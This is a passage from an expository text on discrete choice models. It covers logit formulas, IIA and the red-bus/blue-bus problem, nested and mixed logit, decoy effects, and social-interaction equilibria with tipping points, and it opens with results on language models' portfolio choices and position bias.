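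The untrained models' preferences were less stable. When both letters labelled the same portfolio, several models nearly always chose the same letter. Presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results removed this bias. Among the models with public weights, position alone determined 42 per cent of choices between portfolios designed to be equally good, 14 per cent of choices that traded return against risk, and none where one portfolio was better on both return and risk.

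Changing the prompt also changed the estimates. A more compact layout roughly halved Llama's κ and cut its r from 0.0091 to 0.0002, while Gemma's κ fell by about a fifth and its r barely moved. Asking for an explanation before the answer raised κ in all four models tested, from 0.039 to 0.18 for Llama. So even when the temperature is known and the noise is exactly Gumbel, sharpness with respect to return and risk depends on the prompt as well as the model.

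In another test, the researchers added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. Under the logit formula with fixed utilities, this should not change the odds between the first two, but it did in every model. On the study's scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means no change, Llama scored 0.92 and Gemma 0.12. These scores also depend on κ. The score for each choice is 2/(1 + exp(|D|)), where D is the change in log-odds, which equals κ times the change in the utility gap, so a model with a small κ scores well almost automatically. Converting the average scores roughly back into utility gives a shift worth about 4 percentage points of return for Llama and 2 for Gemma, which makes Llama the less consistent of the two by that measure.

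## Similar options and the independence of irrelevant alternatives

Adding a third portfolio changed the language models' odds between the first two, which cannot happen under the logit formula with fixed utilities. That formula satisfies Luce's axiom, also known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), under which the odds between two options are the same in every choice set that contains both. In the logit formula these odds are exp(βΔ), which depends on no other option. No other model of choice probabilities satisfies IIA, as Seshadri and Ugander (2020) note in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, so a test of IIA is also a test of the logit formula.

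Suppose the city withdraws the commuter's bus. The model keeps the odds of car to train at 2.72 to 1, so the former bus passengers divide between the two in that ratio. The car's share rises from 66.5 to 73.1 per cent and the train's from 24.5 to 26.9, the same proportional increase. *Discrete choice models*, a guide to fitting these models, points out that this fixed ratio is not a defect in itself and can be useful if the model is well specified. A planner can then forecast demand for a new service from its systematic utility alone. But if most bus passengers have no car, nearly all of them will switch to the train, and the forecast will be wrong.

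### The red bus and the blue bus

Commuters choose between a car and a red bus with the same systematic utility, and half take each. The bus company then adds a blue bus with the same route, timetable and fare. If nobody cares about the colour, half the commuters should still drive and the rest should split between the buses. But the logit formula gives each of the three options a one-third share, as Bierlaire shows in *Nested logit models*. The predicted share of drivers therefore falls from one half to one third, even though the new bus differs from the old one only in colour. Objections of this kind go back at least to Gérard Debreu's 1960 review of Luce's book.

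The problem arises because the model treats the noise for the two buses as independent. This noise covers everything the planner has not recorded, such as the walk to the stop or a tendency to feel ill on buses, and almost all of it is the same for both colours. But the model draws a separate value for each bus, so the same person can strongly dislike the red one and like the blue one. Travelling by bus therefore gets two chances at a high noise value, compared with one for the car. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, the problem arises only when some of the options share unrecorded features and others do not. A feature that all the options share cancels out of every comparison.

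With equal utilities, the car's share is exp(βV)/(3 exp(βV)) = 1/3 at every β, so reducing the noise doesn't change it. Like the equal rivals in the discussion of sharpness, n identical copies of an option act like one option with a utility bonus of ln(n)/β. Raising β shrinks this bonus, but the formula multiplies the bonus by β, so having n copies instead of one always raises the log-odds of choosing that option by ln n.

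| Car's utility advantage over each bus | β | Car's share with one bus | Car's share with two buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 50% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 57.6% |
| 1 | 3 | 95.3% | 90.9% |

The car loses fewer percentage points at β = 3 because few people take the bus in the first place, but the odds of taking a bus still double. The forecast also depends on how finely the analyst divides the options. With nine colours of bus and equal utilities, the car's share would be 10 per cent.

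### Correlated noise within a group

The nested logit model repairs this by putting similar options in a group, or nest, whose noise terms are correlated. A new parameter ρ runs from 1, where the noise terms are independent, down to 0, where they are identical. With the two buses in one group and the car on its own, the car's share is

P(car) = exp(βV_car) / [exp(βV_car) + (exp(βV_red/ρ) + exp(βV_blue/ρ))^ρ].

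If all three utilities are equal, this simplifies to 1/(1 + 2^ρ). The correlation between the two buses' noise terms is 1 − ρ². *On the representation of the nested logit model* (Galichon, 2019) traces this correlation formula to work from 1958.

| ρ | Correlation between the buses | Car's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 33.3% |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 38.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 41.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 44.8% |
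| 0 (limit) | 1 | 50% |

The bonus for n copies is now ρ ln(n)/β, which vanishes as ρ goes to 0.

The parameter ρ sets a second noise scale inside the group. Each bus's noise is the sum of a part that both buses share and a Gumbel part of its own. The total has scale 1/β, as before, but the bus's own part has scale ρ/β. The shared part cannot affect the choice between the buses, so people make that choice with sharpness β/ρ. Suppose β = 1, ρ = 0.3 and the blue bus is slower, which lowers its systematic utility by 0.5. Then 84 per cent of bus passengers take the red bus, compared with 62 per cent under the plain logit formula. The car's share of all travellers is 49 per cent, compared with 38 per cent under the plain formula.

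It is not obvious that a suitable shared part exists, because adding it to a Gumbel term has to produce another Gumbel term. Moshe Ben-Akiva and Steven Lerman conjectured in 1985 that it does, and Galichon gives a two-line proof. Set β = 1, let ε be the bus's own Gumbel noise, and let Z be an independent positive random variable for which the average of exp(−tZ) is exp(−t^ρ). Then

P(ε + ln Z ≤ x) = E[exp(−Z exp(−x))] = exp(−exp(−ρx)).

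So ε + ln Z is Gumbel noise with sharpness ρ, and multiplying it by ρ brings the sharpness back to 1. The shared part of the product is ρ ln Z.

IIA still holds inside the group, where the odds of choosing the red bus over the blue bus do not depend on the car. But adding the blue bus now changes the odds of choosing the car over the red bus.

The analyst has to choose the groups, and the data can show that a grouping is wrong. Heiss (2002), in *Specification(s) of Nested Logit Models*, grouped train with bus and plane with car, using data on 210 people travelling between Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne. The estimate of ρ was about 0.55 for the first group and 4.8 for the second. A ρ above 1 would require the shared part to have a negative variance, so Heiss concluded that plane and car did not belong together. Hess (2026), in *Nested logit*, adds that values above 1 can still be consistent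 with utility maximisation over a limited range of data.

Hess also warns about a second version of the model, found in some software, that omits the division by ρ inside the group. With ρ = 0.3 and all three utilities equal to 0, both versions give the car a 45 per cent share. Lowering all three utilities by 2 should leave the shares unchanged, but in the undivided version the car's share falls to 17 per cent. This happens because the undivided version weights a minute of travel time differently on the bus than in the car, even when the analyst specified a single weight for both.

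### Tastes that differ between people

The mixed logit model, in which each person has their own tastes and chooses by the logit formula, can solve the bus problem without grouping the options. Suppose half the commuters prefer the car by 2 units of utility and the other half prefer buses by 2 units, with β = 1 for everyone.

| | Car's share with one bus | Car's share with two buses | Odds of car to red bus, before and after |
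|---|---|---|---|
| People who prefer cars | 88.1% | 78.7% | 7.39 and 7.39 |
| People who prefer buses | 11.9% | 6.3% | 0.14 and 0.14 |
| Everyone | 50% | 42.5% | 1 and 1.48 |

Each person's choices satisfy IIA, but the population's combined choices do not. Most of the red bus's passengers are people who like buses, so the blue bus takes more of its passengers from the red bus than from the car. If the preferences were 5 units instead of 2, the car would keep a 49.5 per cent share.

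Galichon shows that the nested logit can be seen as a mixed logit. The shared part of the noise then represents how much a particular person likes buses in general, which varies across the population.

McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, prove that a mixed logit can match the choice probabilities of almost any random utility model to any desired accuracy. The conditions are mild: the options must be distinct, their recorded attributes must lie in a bounded range, utility must be bounded and change continuously with the attributes, and exact ties must have zero probability. They prove this by approximating each person's true utility with a polynomial in the attributes that has random coefficients, then adding a little Gumbel noise.

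The theorem is therefore no evidence that real noise is Gumbel. The model's flexibility comes mostly from the random coefficients, and McFadden and Train say that normal noise could replace the Gumbel terms, though this would require more computation. They also point out that analysts can't learn from the theorem which distribution of tastes to use or how many polynomial terms they need, and that the data may not be enough to estimate the model. Train later called the theorem "an existence proof only". However, McFadden and Train cite simulations in which fairly simple mixtures captured quite complex differences in taste.

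Many analysts leave out the polynomial terms, and *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026) shows that this can limit which preferences the model can describe. Suppose three hotels differ only in price, at £50, £100 and £150, and each person's systematic utility is linear in price, plus a constant for each hotel that is the same for everyone. The middle hotel's systematic utility is then the average of the other two plus a fixed amount. If that amount is positive, nobody's systematic utility can be lowest for the middle hotel, and if it is negative, nobody's can be highest. So whatever the distribution of tastes, the model cannot describe a town where some people firmly prefer the middle hotel and others firmly rank it last.

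The paper proves that, apart from special cases, a mixed logit of this kind needs at least one fewer recorded characteristic than there are options to approximate every random utility model across choice sets. In an application to DVD sales with four products and two characteristics, the model could not closely approximate 12 of the 24 possible rankings. It also could not produce substantial switching between products 1 and 3, or between products 2 and 4, so a shop that relied on it could withdraw the wrong product.

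### Tests of IIA with and without a disaster

The standard statistical tests of IIA estimate the model with and without one of the options and check whether the parameters change. Seshadri and Ugander report that simulations have shown these tests often reject IIA when it is true and accept it when it is false. They also prove that the problem is partly unavoidable, because a test that can detect any violation needs a number of observations at least proportional to √d, where d is the sum of the sizes of all the choice sets. If the test covers every possible choice set, going from 20 options to 30 multiplies this minimum by about 39. Testing only for violations in a few specified choice sets can require far less data.

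Hospital closures provide a test of this narrower kind. Raval, Rosenbaum and Wilson (2021), in *Using Disaster Induced Closures to Evaluate Discrete Choice Models of Hospital Demand*, studied six American hospitals that closed suddenly because of an earthquake, two tornadoes and Superstorm Sandy. They fitted eight logit models to admissions from before each disaster and predicted where the closed hospital's patients would go. They then compared the predicted and actual diversion ratios, each of which is a remaining hospital's gain in share divided by the closed hospital's former share. The six closures gave 94 of these ratios.

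The simplest model treats all patients in an area alike, so under IIA the displaced patients go to the other hospitals in proportion to their existing shares. In reality, they were much more concentrated. The model predicted too few patients for the hospitals that received the most, and its shortfall grew by about 6 percentage points for every additional 10 points of displaced patients that a hospital received. In models that included travel time and a separate constant for each hospital, the shortfall grew by just under 4 points. For a hospital that took in 40 per cent of the displaced patients, these fitted lines imply a prediction of about 20 per cent from the simplest model and about 27 per cent from the better ones. These figures exclude elective admissions, which patients might have postponed after a disaster.

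The models especially underestimated switching to nearby hospitals. One likely explanation is that the closed hospital's patients disliked travelling more than the average patient in the area did, just as the red bus's passengers like buses more than the average commuter does. When Raval and colleagues let the dislike of travel vary between people with the same recorded characteristics, the model's performance improved by 20 to 25 per cent.

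Some of the remaining error has a source other than the failure of IIA. After NYU Langone closed, many of its doctors moved to one hospital, and the models substantially underestimated how many patients went there. If patients followed their doctors, the move made that hospital more attractive, and a model fitted to earlier data could not have predicted the change even with the right pattern of substitution.

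### Decoys

Every random utility model satisfies regularity, which means that adding an option cannot raise the probability of choosing one that was already there. This holds even when noise is correlated or tastes vary, as long as the new option leaves the utilities of the old ones unchanged. The bus and hospital examples satisfy regularity, even though the new or missing option changes the odds between the others. Rational inattention can violate it.

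Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, set out to violate regularity. One of their examples uses three six-packs of beer.

| | Price | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

The decoy costs the same as the target and has a lower rating, so it is clearly worse than the target. It isn't clearly worse than the competitor, which costs more. Almost nobody should buy the decoy, and in the experiment people chose it only about 2 per cent of the time.

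Huber and colleagues asked 153 business students to choose among products of six kinds, including cars, restaurants and television sets. Comparing different groups of students, they found that a decoy raised the target's share by an average of 9.2 percentage points. The share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons, and one car's share rose from 44 to 66 per cent. The effect was weaker when 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys. The target's share was 56 per cent with a decoy and 53 per cent without. Huber and colleagues suggest that some students repeated their earlier answers.

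Grouping the decoy with the target in a nested logit would push the prediction further in the wrong direction, because similar options in that model take customers from each other. The decoy may help the target by widening the range of quality on offer, which makes the competitor's 20-point advantage look smaller. Decoys that widened the range on the target's weaker attribute worked best, raising the target's share by 13 points on average. But more extreme decoys of this type worked no better than moderate ones, so the range cannot be the whole explanation.

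Researchers have since had trouble reproducing the effect outside such stylised choices. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reports that only 11 of 91 attempts, covering 23 kinds of product, produced a reliable effect. Describing the products in words or showing pictures of them made the effect much smaller. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) describes the effect as robust when people choose between things they value, but inconsistent when they judge what they see, with some studies finding the reverse.

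A meta-analysis in *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands* found that decoys violated IIA throughout, but violated regularity only when the target was the higher-quality brand. If a new option only changes the odds between the old ones, which violates IIA but not regularity, a nested or mixed logit may be able to describe the data. If it raises the share of an old option, which violates regularity, no distribution of noise or tastes will be enough, and the model has to let the options' utilities depend on what else is available.

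## When people respond to the average choice of others

An option's utility can depend on how many people choose it. Cycling to work feels safer on a street full of cyclists, and a messaging app is more useful when friends have it. Each person then responds to other people's choices and also influences them. Each person's logit curve is smooth, so a small change in utility causes a small change in their choice probability. But the population can have several possible outcomes, and a small change in utility can make it jump from one to another.

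### Deriving the equation for the average choice

The standard model comes from Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*. Suppose everyone in a large town either cycles to work or drives. Code cycling as ω = +1 and driving as ω = −1, and let m be the average choice. If a share p of the town cycles, m = 2p − 1, so m runs from −1, when everybody drives, to +1, when everybody cycles. The systematic utility of choice ω is

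V(ω) = hω + Jmω.

The built-in preference h is the private pull towards cycling, and the feedback strength J is the weight people give to the average choice of others. Cycling has utility h + Jm and driving has −(h + Jm), so the utility gap is 2(h + Jm). The two-option logit formula gives

P(cycle) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2β(h + Jm))).

A person's average choice is the probability of cycling minus the probability of driving:

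P(cycle) − P(drive) = [1 − exp(−2β(h + Jm))] / [1 + exp(−2β(h + Jm))] = tanh(β(h + Jm)).

The function tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is the logistic curve stretched to run from −1 to +1. In a large town the chance differences between people average out, so if everybody expects the average choice to be m, the actual average is tanh(β(h + Jm)). The expectation is correct only if

m = tanh(β(h + Jm)).

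A value of m that satisfies this equation is a self-consistent equilibrium. People must expect the average choice correctly, but they do not need to know one another's noise.

*Identification of Social Interactions* (Blume, Brock and colleagues, 2010) derives the same equation by assuming that people want to conform. Suppose a person whose choice ω differs from the average m loses (J/2)(ω − m)². Because ω² is always 1, this loss equals (J/2)(1 + m²) − Jmω. The first term is the same for cyclists and drivers, so it cannot affect the choice. The second term is the feedback term in V.

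### One equilibrium or three

When h = 0, people have no built-in preference. If they expect an average choice of m, the average choice that results is tanh(βJm). On a graph of the resulting average against the expected one, the equilibria are the points where this curve meets the diagonal. One of them is always m = 0, because people who expect an even split have no reason to lean either way.

To the right of zero, the curve starts with slope βJ and gets steadily flatter. If βJ is at most 1, the curve starts no steeper than the diagonal and then falls below it, so the two never meet again. If βJ is greater than 1, the curve starts above the diagonal. Its height always stays below 1, so it is below the diagonal at m = 1 and must have crossed it before then. It crosses only once, because its slope at the crossing is already less than the diagonal's and keeps decreasing. The left half of the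 graph is the mirror image, so there are three equilibria in total when βJ is greater than 1.

The following results are for J = 1.

| β | Equilibrium values of m | Share who cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.05 | −0.37, 0, 0.37 | 31.5%, 50%, 68.5% |
| 1.5 | −0.86, 0, 0.86 | 7%, 50%, 93% |

When there are three equilibria, the middle one is unstable. Suppose 55 per cent of the town cycles one week, and each week everybody responds to the previous week's average. At β = 0.8 the share falls to 54.0, then 53.2, and eventually settles at 50 per cent. At β = 1.5 it rises to 57.4, 61.0, then 65.9, and eventually settles at 93 per cent. Two towns with identical residents and streets can therefore end up with 93 and 7 per cent cycling if they start on opposite sides of an even split.

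Blume and colleagues explain why a low β rules this out. When the noise is large, many people have a strong private reason to cycle or drive, and too few would follow a majority. At J = 1, switching from everybody driving to everybody cycling moves the utility gap from −2 to 2. The difference between a person's two noise terms has a standard deviation of 2.27 at β = 0.8, so private reasons often outweigh the influence of even a unanimous town. At β = 1.5, the standard deviation is only 1.21.

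### How feedback multiplies a small push

Feedback matters below the threshold too. Suppose the town installs bicycle racks, which raises h slightly above zero. The direct effect on m is β times the increase in h. The higher m then makes cycling more attractive, which adds βJ times the direct effect, and that increase adds (βJ)² times the direct effect, and so on. The total is the direct effect multiplied by

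1 + βJ + (βJ)² + … = 1/(1 − βJ).

At J = 1, the multiplier is 2 when β = 0.5 and 10 when β = 0.9. At β = 0.9, increasing h by 0.01 raises the share of cyclists from 50 per cent to 50.45 per cent without feedback and to 54.4 per cent with feedback.

Larger pushes have a smaller multiplier. Increasing h by 0.1 raises the share to 54.5 per cent without feedback and 73.9 per cent with it, a multiplier of 5.3. The multiplier shrinks because the slope of the response curve, βJ(1 − m²), falls as m moves away from zero and fewer people remain close to indifferent. The multiplier for a further small push is 1/(1 − βJ(1 − m²)).

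If a trial subsidizes only a few scattered residents, the town's average choice hardly changes, so the trial measures only the direct effect. Giving everyone the same subsidy could have several times the effect per person.

### Tipping points and delayed return

Above the threshold, a slow change in h can produce a sudden change in behaviour. Take βJ = 1.5 and start with h so low that nearly everybody drives. As h rises, the equilibrium with few cyclists survives until the response curve only just touches the diagonal. At that point the slope of the curve is 1:

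βJ(1 − m²) = 1, so m² = 1 − 1/1.5 = 1/3 and m = ±0.577.

Solving the equilibrium equation for βh gives βh = artanh(m) − βJm, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. At m = −0.577, βh = −0.658 + 0.866 = 0.208. By symmetry, the other tipping point is at βh = −0.208. There are three equilibria only when βh lies between these values.

The table follows the town as h slowly rises and then slowly falls.

| βh | Share who cycle, h rising | Share who cycle, h falling |
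|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| −0.2 | 4.1% | 82.4% |
| −0.1 | 5.3% | 90.1% |
| 0 | 7.1% | 92.9% |
| 0.1 | 9.9% | 94.7% |
| 0.2 | 17.6% | 95.9% |
| 0.3 | 96.8% | 96.8% |

As h rises, the share of people who cycle reaches 21 per cent at the tipping point and then jumps to 96 per cent. Lowering h slightly does not reverse the jump. Most people keep cycling until βh falls to −0.208, where the share drops from 79 to 4 per cent. This delayed return is called hysteresis, and it means that a temporary subsidy can have a permanent effect. If the city uses a subsidy to raise βh from 0 to 0.25, waits for the jump and then withdraws the subsidy, 93 per cent of people go on cycling.

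A temporary change in behaviour can also move the town to the high equilibrium. At βh = 0.1, the unstable middle equilibrium has 40 per cent of people cycling. If a fuel shortage briefly raises the share above that, the town moves to the high equilibrium. Otherwise, it returns to 10 per cent.

The range of βh with several equilibria widens quickly as βJ rises. It extends 0.007 on either side of zero at βJ = 1.05 and 0.53 at βJ = 2. Just above the threshold, jumps can therefore occur only if the population has almost no built-in preference.

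Michard and Bouchaud, in *Theory of collective opinion shifts*, looked for signs of this feedback in European birth rates between 1950 and 2000, the spread of mobile phones in the 1990s, and the way applause dies out after concerts. In their model, each person has a fixed opinion, and an influence shared by everyone, such as easier access to birth control, changes slowly. They tested how the peak speed of a change is related to its duration. Without imitation, the peak speed is inversely proportional to the duration.

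Imitation alters this relation near the threshold. Let δ = 1 − βJ be a small positive number. For small m, the equilibrium equation is approximately δm + m³/3 = βh. The multiplier reaches a maximum of 1/δ and falls off once m³/3 is comparable to δm, which happens when m is around √δ and βh is around δ^1.5. Halving δ therefore doubles the height of the peak and divides its width by 2.8, so the height is proportional to width^(−2/3).

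Michard and Bouchaud estimated exponents of 0.62 for birth rates, 0.71 for mobile phones and 0.64 for applause, all closer to 2/3 than to 1. Some applause also stopped abruptly, as the model predicts above the threshold. American crime figures varied too little between states to provide a test. The three results fit the model, but the evidence is indirect because nobody measured imitation itself and the test assumes that the common pull changed at a similar rate in every country.

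### Why the threshold can be 1, 2 or 4

Papers on this model give different thresholds for βJ because they define J differently. *Discrete Choices under Social Influence* (Gordon, Nadal and colleagues, 2007) and *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions* (Volpe, 2026) code the choices as 0 and 1, as many other economists do, so the utility gap is h + Jp, where p is the share choosing 1. In a two-option example in *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (Wang, 2026), the gap is m.

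| Version | Utility gap | Change in the gap as p goes from 0 to 1 | Threshold for βJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brock and Durlauf | 2(h + Jm) | 4J | 1 |
| Wang's example, with J added | Jm | 2J | 2 |
| Gordon and colleagues; Volpe | h + Jp | J | 4 |

All three thresholds express the same condition. The logistic curve has a slope of at most β/4, so an extra unit of utility gap raises the share by at most β/4. The strength of the feedback is the change in the utility gap as the population goes from unanimous rejection to unanimous adoption. In every row, the maximum slope times this change equals 1 at the threshold. Several equilibria become possible when the product exceeds 1, which happens when the gap changes by more than 4/β.

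Gordon and colleagues show how the threshold depends on the shape of the noise. For any smooth distribution with a single peak, the gap must change by more than 1 divided by the peak density of the noise difference. This is 2.21 standard deviations for logistic differences and 2.51 for normal ones, which have a lower peak density at the same standard deviation. The peak matters because it determines the largest share of people who can be close to indifferent at the same time.

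Whether choices are coded 0/1 or −1/+1 makes no difference to behaviour, but it can change conclusions about welfare. In the 0/1 version, only adopters benefit from other adopters. Gordon and colleagues show that the equilibrium with more adopters is then better for everyone who adopts in it and no worse for the rest. In the −1/+1 version, drivers also benefit from other drivers, and at h = 0 the two stable equilibria are equally good. Data on choices cannot distinguish the two versions, so they cannot show by themselves that a town is stuck in the worse of two equilibria.

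### Lasting tastes and passing moods

So far the noise could represent either lasting differences between people or moods that change from day to day. McFadden called these two models formally equivalent, but Gordon and colleagues point out that they generally are not when people influence one another. A person's utility then depends on what others did before, so the history of choices matters.

In their model, person i has a fixed willingness to pay H_i and buys a product at price P if H_i + Jp − P is positive. The share of buyers must therefore satisfy

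p = share of people with H_i > P − Jp.

If willingness to pay has a logistic distribution, this is the same equation as before in 0/1 coding. Gordon and colleagues list three conditions under which the two kinds of noise give the same equilibria for the population, and they say that the agreement holds essentially only under these conditions:

- The curve that gives the choice probability under changing noise has the same shape as the cumulative distribution of the fixed tastes.
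- Under changing noise, people reach the equilibrium by repeatedly choosing their best option given a simple estimate of what others are doing.
- The population is infinitely large, so that chance variation in the total disappears.

Even when all three hold, individuals behave differently depending on whether their tastes are fixed or their noise takes a new value each day. In the β = 1.5 equilibrium where 93 per cent of people cycle, nobody switches if tastes are fixed, but about 13 per cent switch from one day to the next if the noise changes daily. In a small town, these switches could occasionally add up and move the population to the other equilibrium, whereas people with fixed tastes would keep making the same choices.

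### More than two options

Suppose people choose among n options, and let x_i be the share who choose option i. Wang writes the utility of option i as b_i + Σ_j W_ij x_j. Here b_i is the fixed part, and W_ij is the effect of option j's popularity on the utility of option i. The equilibrium condition is again the logit formula with the shares on both sides:

x_i = exp(β(b_i + Σ_j W_ij x_j)) / Σ_k exp(β(b_k + Σ_j W_kj x_j)).

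Wang proves that a simple condition guarantees a single equilibrium. To do this, Wang takes two possible sets of shares and checks whether they get closer together when people respond to them.

The first step measures the feedback. The differences between two sets of shares add up to zero, because one option can gain only what others lose. The matrix W turns these differences into differences in utility. Adding the same amount to every utility changes no choices, so Wang subtracts the average of the utility differences. Let w be the largest factor by which this process can multiply the length of the list of differences, where length means the square root of the sum of squares. Wang writes this factor as ‖ΠWΠ‖, a spectral norm, where Π stands for subtracting the average.

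The second step bounds how much the shares respond to a change in utilities. If the vector of utility changes has Euclidean length 1, the vector of share changes has length at most β/2. This bound is β times the largest possible variance of the utility changes across options, weighted by the choice probabilities. Two entries of a vector of length 1 differ by at most √2, and a variance is at most a quarter of the squared range, so the variance here is at most 1/2. The extreme case is two options with half of the choices each.

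One round of responses therefore multiplies the distance between any two sets of shares by at most βw/2. If

βw < 2,

every pair of starting points gets closer with each round. There can then be only one equilibrium, and the population reaches it from any starting point. Earlier proofs used β instead of β/2 as the limit on the response, so they guaranteed this only for βw < 1. The result also covers several populations that each have their own β, if the influence on each population is multiplied by that population's β.

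For Wang's two-option example, w = 1 and the condition is exact, since new equilibria appear as soon as β exceeds 2. With more options, the condition can be stricter than necessary. Suppose three equally good messaging apps each gain utility J times their share of users, so w = J. Wang's condition guarantees a single equilibrium up to βJ = 2, but solving the equations directly shows that the even split remains the only equilibrium until βJ ≈ 2.75. At that point three new equilibria appear, each with about 58 per cent of users on one app and 21 per cent on each of the other two. The even split remains stable until βJ = 3.

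With three apps, the market stays evenly divided as β slowly increases until βJ = 3. One app then suddenly becomes dominant. In the two-option model with h = 0, by contrast, the uneven equilibria start close to 50–50 and gradually move apart. *Multinomial Choice with Social Interactions* gives conditions under which a many-option logit model has several equilibria and extends the analysis to other kinds of noise.

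### Unequal and negative influences

People rarely give everyone's choices the same weight, and sometimes they want to be different. Volpe divides the population into types, such as boys and girls, and lets J_kl be the influence of type l on type k. These numbers form a matrix and can be positive or negative. With choices coded 0 and 1, the share of type k who choose 1 is

p_k = F(h_k + Σ_l J_kl p_l),

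where F is the cumulative distribution of the noise difference, for example the logistic curve.

To test whether an equilibrium is stable, Volpe multiplies each J_kl by the slope of type k's response. Each product is the effect of a small change in type l's share on type k's share in the next round. These products form a matrix whose spectral radius (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) is the factor by which a disturbance eventually grows or shrinks per round. The equilibrium is stable if this factor is below 1 and unstable if it is above 1. For a single type, the factor reduces to the product of slope and feedback.

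Suppose boys and girls each have an influence of 3 on their own sex and −2 on the other, with β = 1 and h set so that a 50 per cent share in both groups is an equilibrium. The slope there is 1/4. If both shares rise together, the influences partly cancel, and the disturbance shrinks because it is multiplied by (3 − 2)/4 = 0.25. If the boys' share rises while the girls' share falls, the influences reinforce each other, and the disturbance grows because it is multiplied by (3 + 2)/4 = 1.25. The groups then split until about 86 per cent of one and 14 per cent of the other choose the option. The starting point determines which group has the higher share. The overall share stays at 50 per cent, so anyone who looked only at the average would miss the change.

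The direction of influence also matters. If managers influence their staff but staff do not influence managers, a disturbance passes down the hierarchy once and disappears. Volpe shows that such a hierarchy has a single stable equilibrium, however strong the influence is. Wang's condition can still fail here, because it limits how much differences can grow in a single round, and strong one-way influence can enlarge them at first.

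Strong negative influence within a type can also produce a single, unstable equilibrium. For example, if everybody avoids whichever café was crowded yesterday, the crowd can overshoot from one café to the other.

Negative influence between types can also mean that no equilibrium is best for everyone. In Volpe's example, a vaccine would benefit two groups, but each group prefers to differ from the other. If these preferences are strong enough, most of the first group is vaccinated in one equilibrium and most of the second group in another. Each group is better off in the equilibrium where most of its own members are vaccinated, and a campaign that raises uptake in one group lowers it in the other.

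### Peer influence or shared circumstances

Suppose 93 per cent of the students in one school do something that only 7 per cent do in another. Strong peer influence could explain this, with βJ = 1.5 and no built-in preference in either school. Built-in preferences could also explain it, with βh = 1.29 in the first school, βh = −1.29 in the second and no peer influence. The two explanations predict the same shares but have very different consequences for policy, because only the first implies tipping points.

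Blume and colleagues describe three obstacles to telling such explanations apart:

- Students may respond to their classmates' choices or to their classmates' fixed characteristics, such as family income, which also affect those choices.
- The whole group may share circumstances that the researcher does not observe, such as a good teacher or a shop that sells cigarettes to children.
- People may choose their group because they already resemble its members.

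Bisin, Moro and Topa (2011), in *The Empirical Content of Models with Multiple Equilibria in Economies with Social Interactions*, fitted extensions of Brock and Durlauf's model to smoking among American teenagers in the 1994–95 school year. Their estimates implied several equilibria in 40 of the 41 schools they simulated. Smoking was about 15 per cent higher than if every school had been in its lowest-smoking equilibrium, but about 70 per cent lower than in a simulation without peer influence. Peer influence can reduce smoking because conformity discourages it wherever most students do not smoke. However, they did not account for unobserved shared circumstances or the sorting of similar students into the same groups, so some of the influence they estimated may come from these sources.

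In a linear model, the average choice moves in exact proportion to the group's circumstances, so a regression cannot separate their effects. Charles Manski called this the reflection problem. In a logit model the relation is curved, so researchers can estimate J, the strength of people's response to the average choice, but only if they observe all the relevant shared circumstances.

Volpe's solution is to compare different types of people within the same group. Let α be the effect of everything that a class shares, and set β to 1. The log-odds of success are

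boys: h_b + α + J_bb p_b + J_bg p_g

girls: h_g + α + J_gb p_b + J_gg p_g,

where b stands for boys and g for girls. Subtracting the second line from the first removes α, whatever it contains:

(h_b − h_g) + (J_bb − J_gb)p_b + (J_bg − J_gg)p_g.

Data from many classes can then show whether boys' success has more influence on other boys than on girls. But this approach can estimate only differences in influence. A difference of 4 could mean that boys' success has an influence of 4 on boys and none on girls, or none on boys and −4 on girls.

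Influence is also hard to estimate because people in the model respond to the share they expect, while researchers observe the actual share. In a class of ten boys who each have a 50 per cent chance of success, the actual share typically differs from 50 per cent by about 16 points. A class that does well by chance has both a high observed share and high observed log-odds, which looks like influence even if there is none. In one of Volpe's simulations the true influence was 0.5, and an ordinary regression overestimated it fivefold in groups of 100 people and twofold in groups of 500. The bias became small only in groups of about 5,000.

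To correct this, Volpe randomly splits each group in two and uses the average in one part to predict the average in the other. Luck in one part is unrelated to luck in the other, so the variation that one part predicts in the other reflects the shared expectation. Volpe also corrects for the bias that comes from taking the log-odds of a noisy share.

Volpe applied the method to two large experiments. The first, Project STAR, randomly assigned Tennessee children to classes when they started school in 1985. The data cover about 6,200 children in 321 classes, and success means a test score in the top half of the state. The second offered free deworming treatment at 75 schools in Kenya, where about three quarters of the eligible students took it in a given year. "Younger" in the table means 13 or under. Girls over 13 were not eligible.

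| Difference in influence | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, maths: boys on boys minus boys on girls | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| Tennessee, maths: girls on girls minus girls on boys | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| Tennessee, reading: boys on boys minus boys on girls | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| Tennessee, reading: girls on girls minus girls on boys | 4.7 | 0.8 |
| Kenya: younger girls on younger girls minus on younger boys | 12.3 | 5.0 |
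| Kenya: younger boys on younger boys minus on younger girls | 15.6 | 5.2 |
| Kenya: older boys on older boys minus on younger boys | 3.1 | 1.0 |

In both experiments, children responded more positively to the choices or results of children like themselves. In Tennessee, a rise of 10 percentage points in the expected success of boys increased boys' log-odds of success in maths by about 0.48 more than girls'. If girls did not respond, this would raise a boy's chance of success from 50 to 62 per cent. The estimated difference in built-in performance between boys and girls was close to zero.

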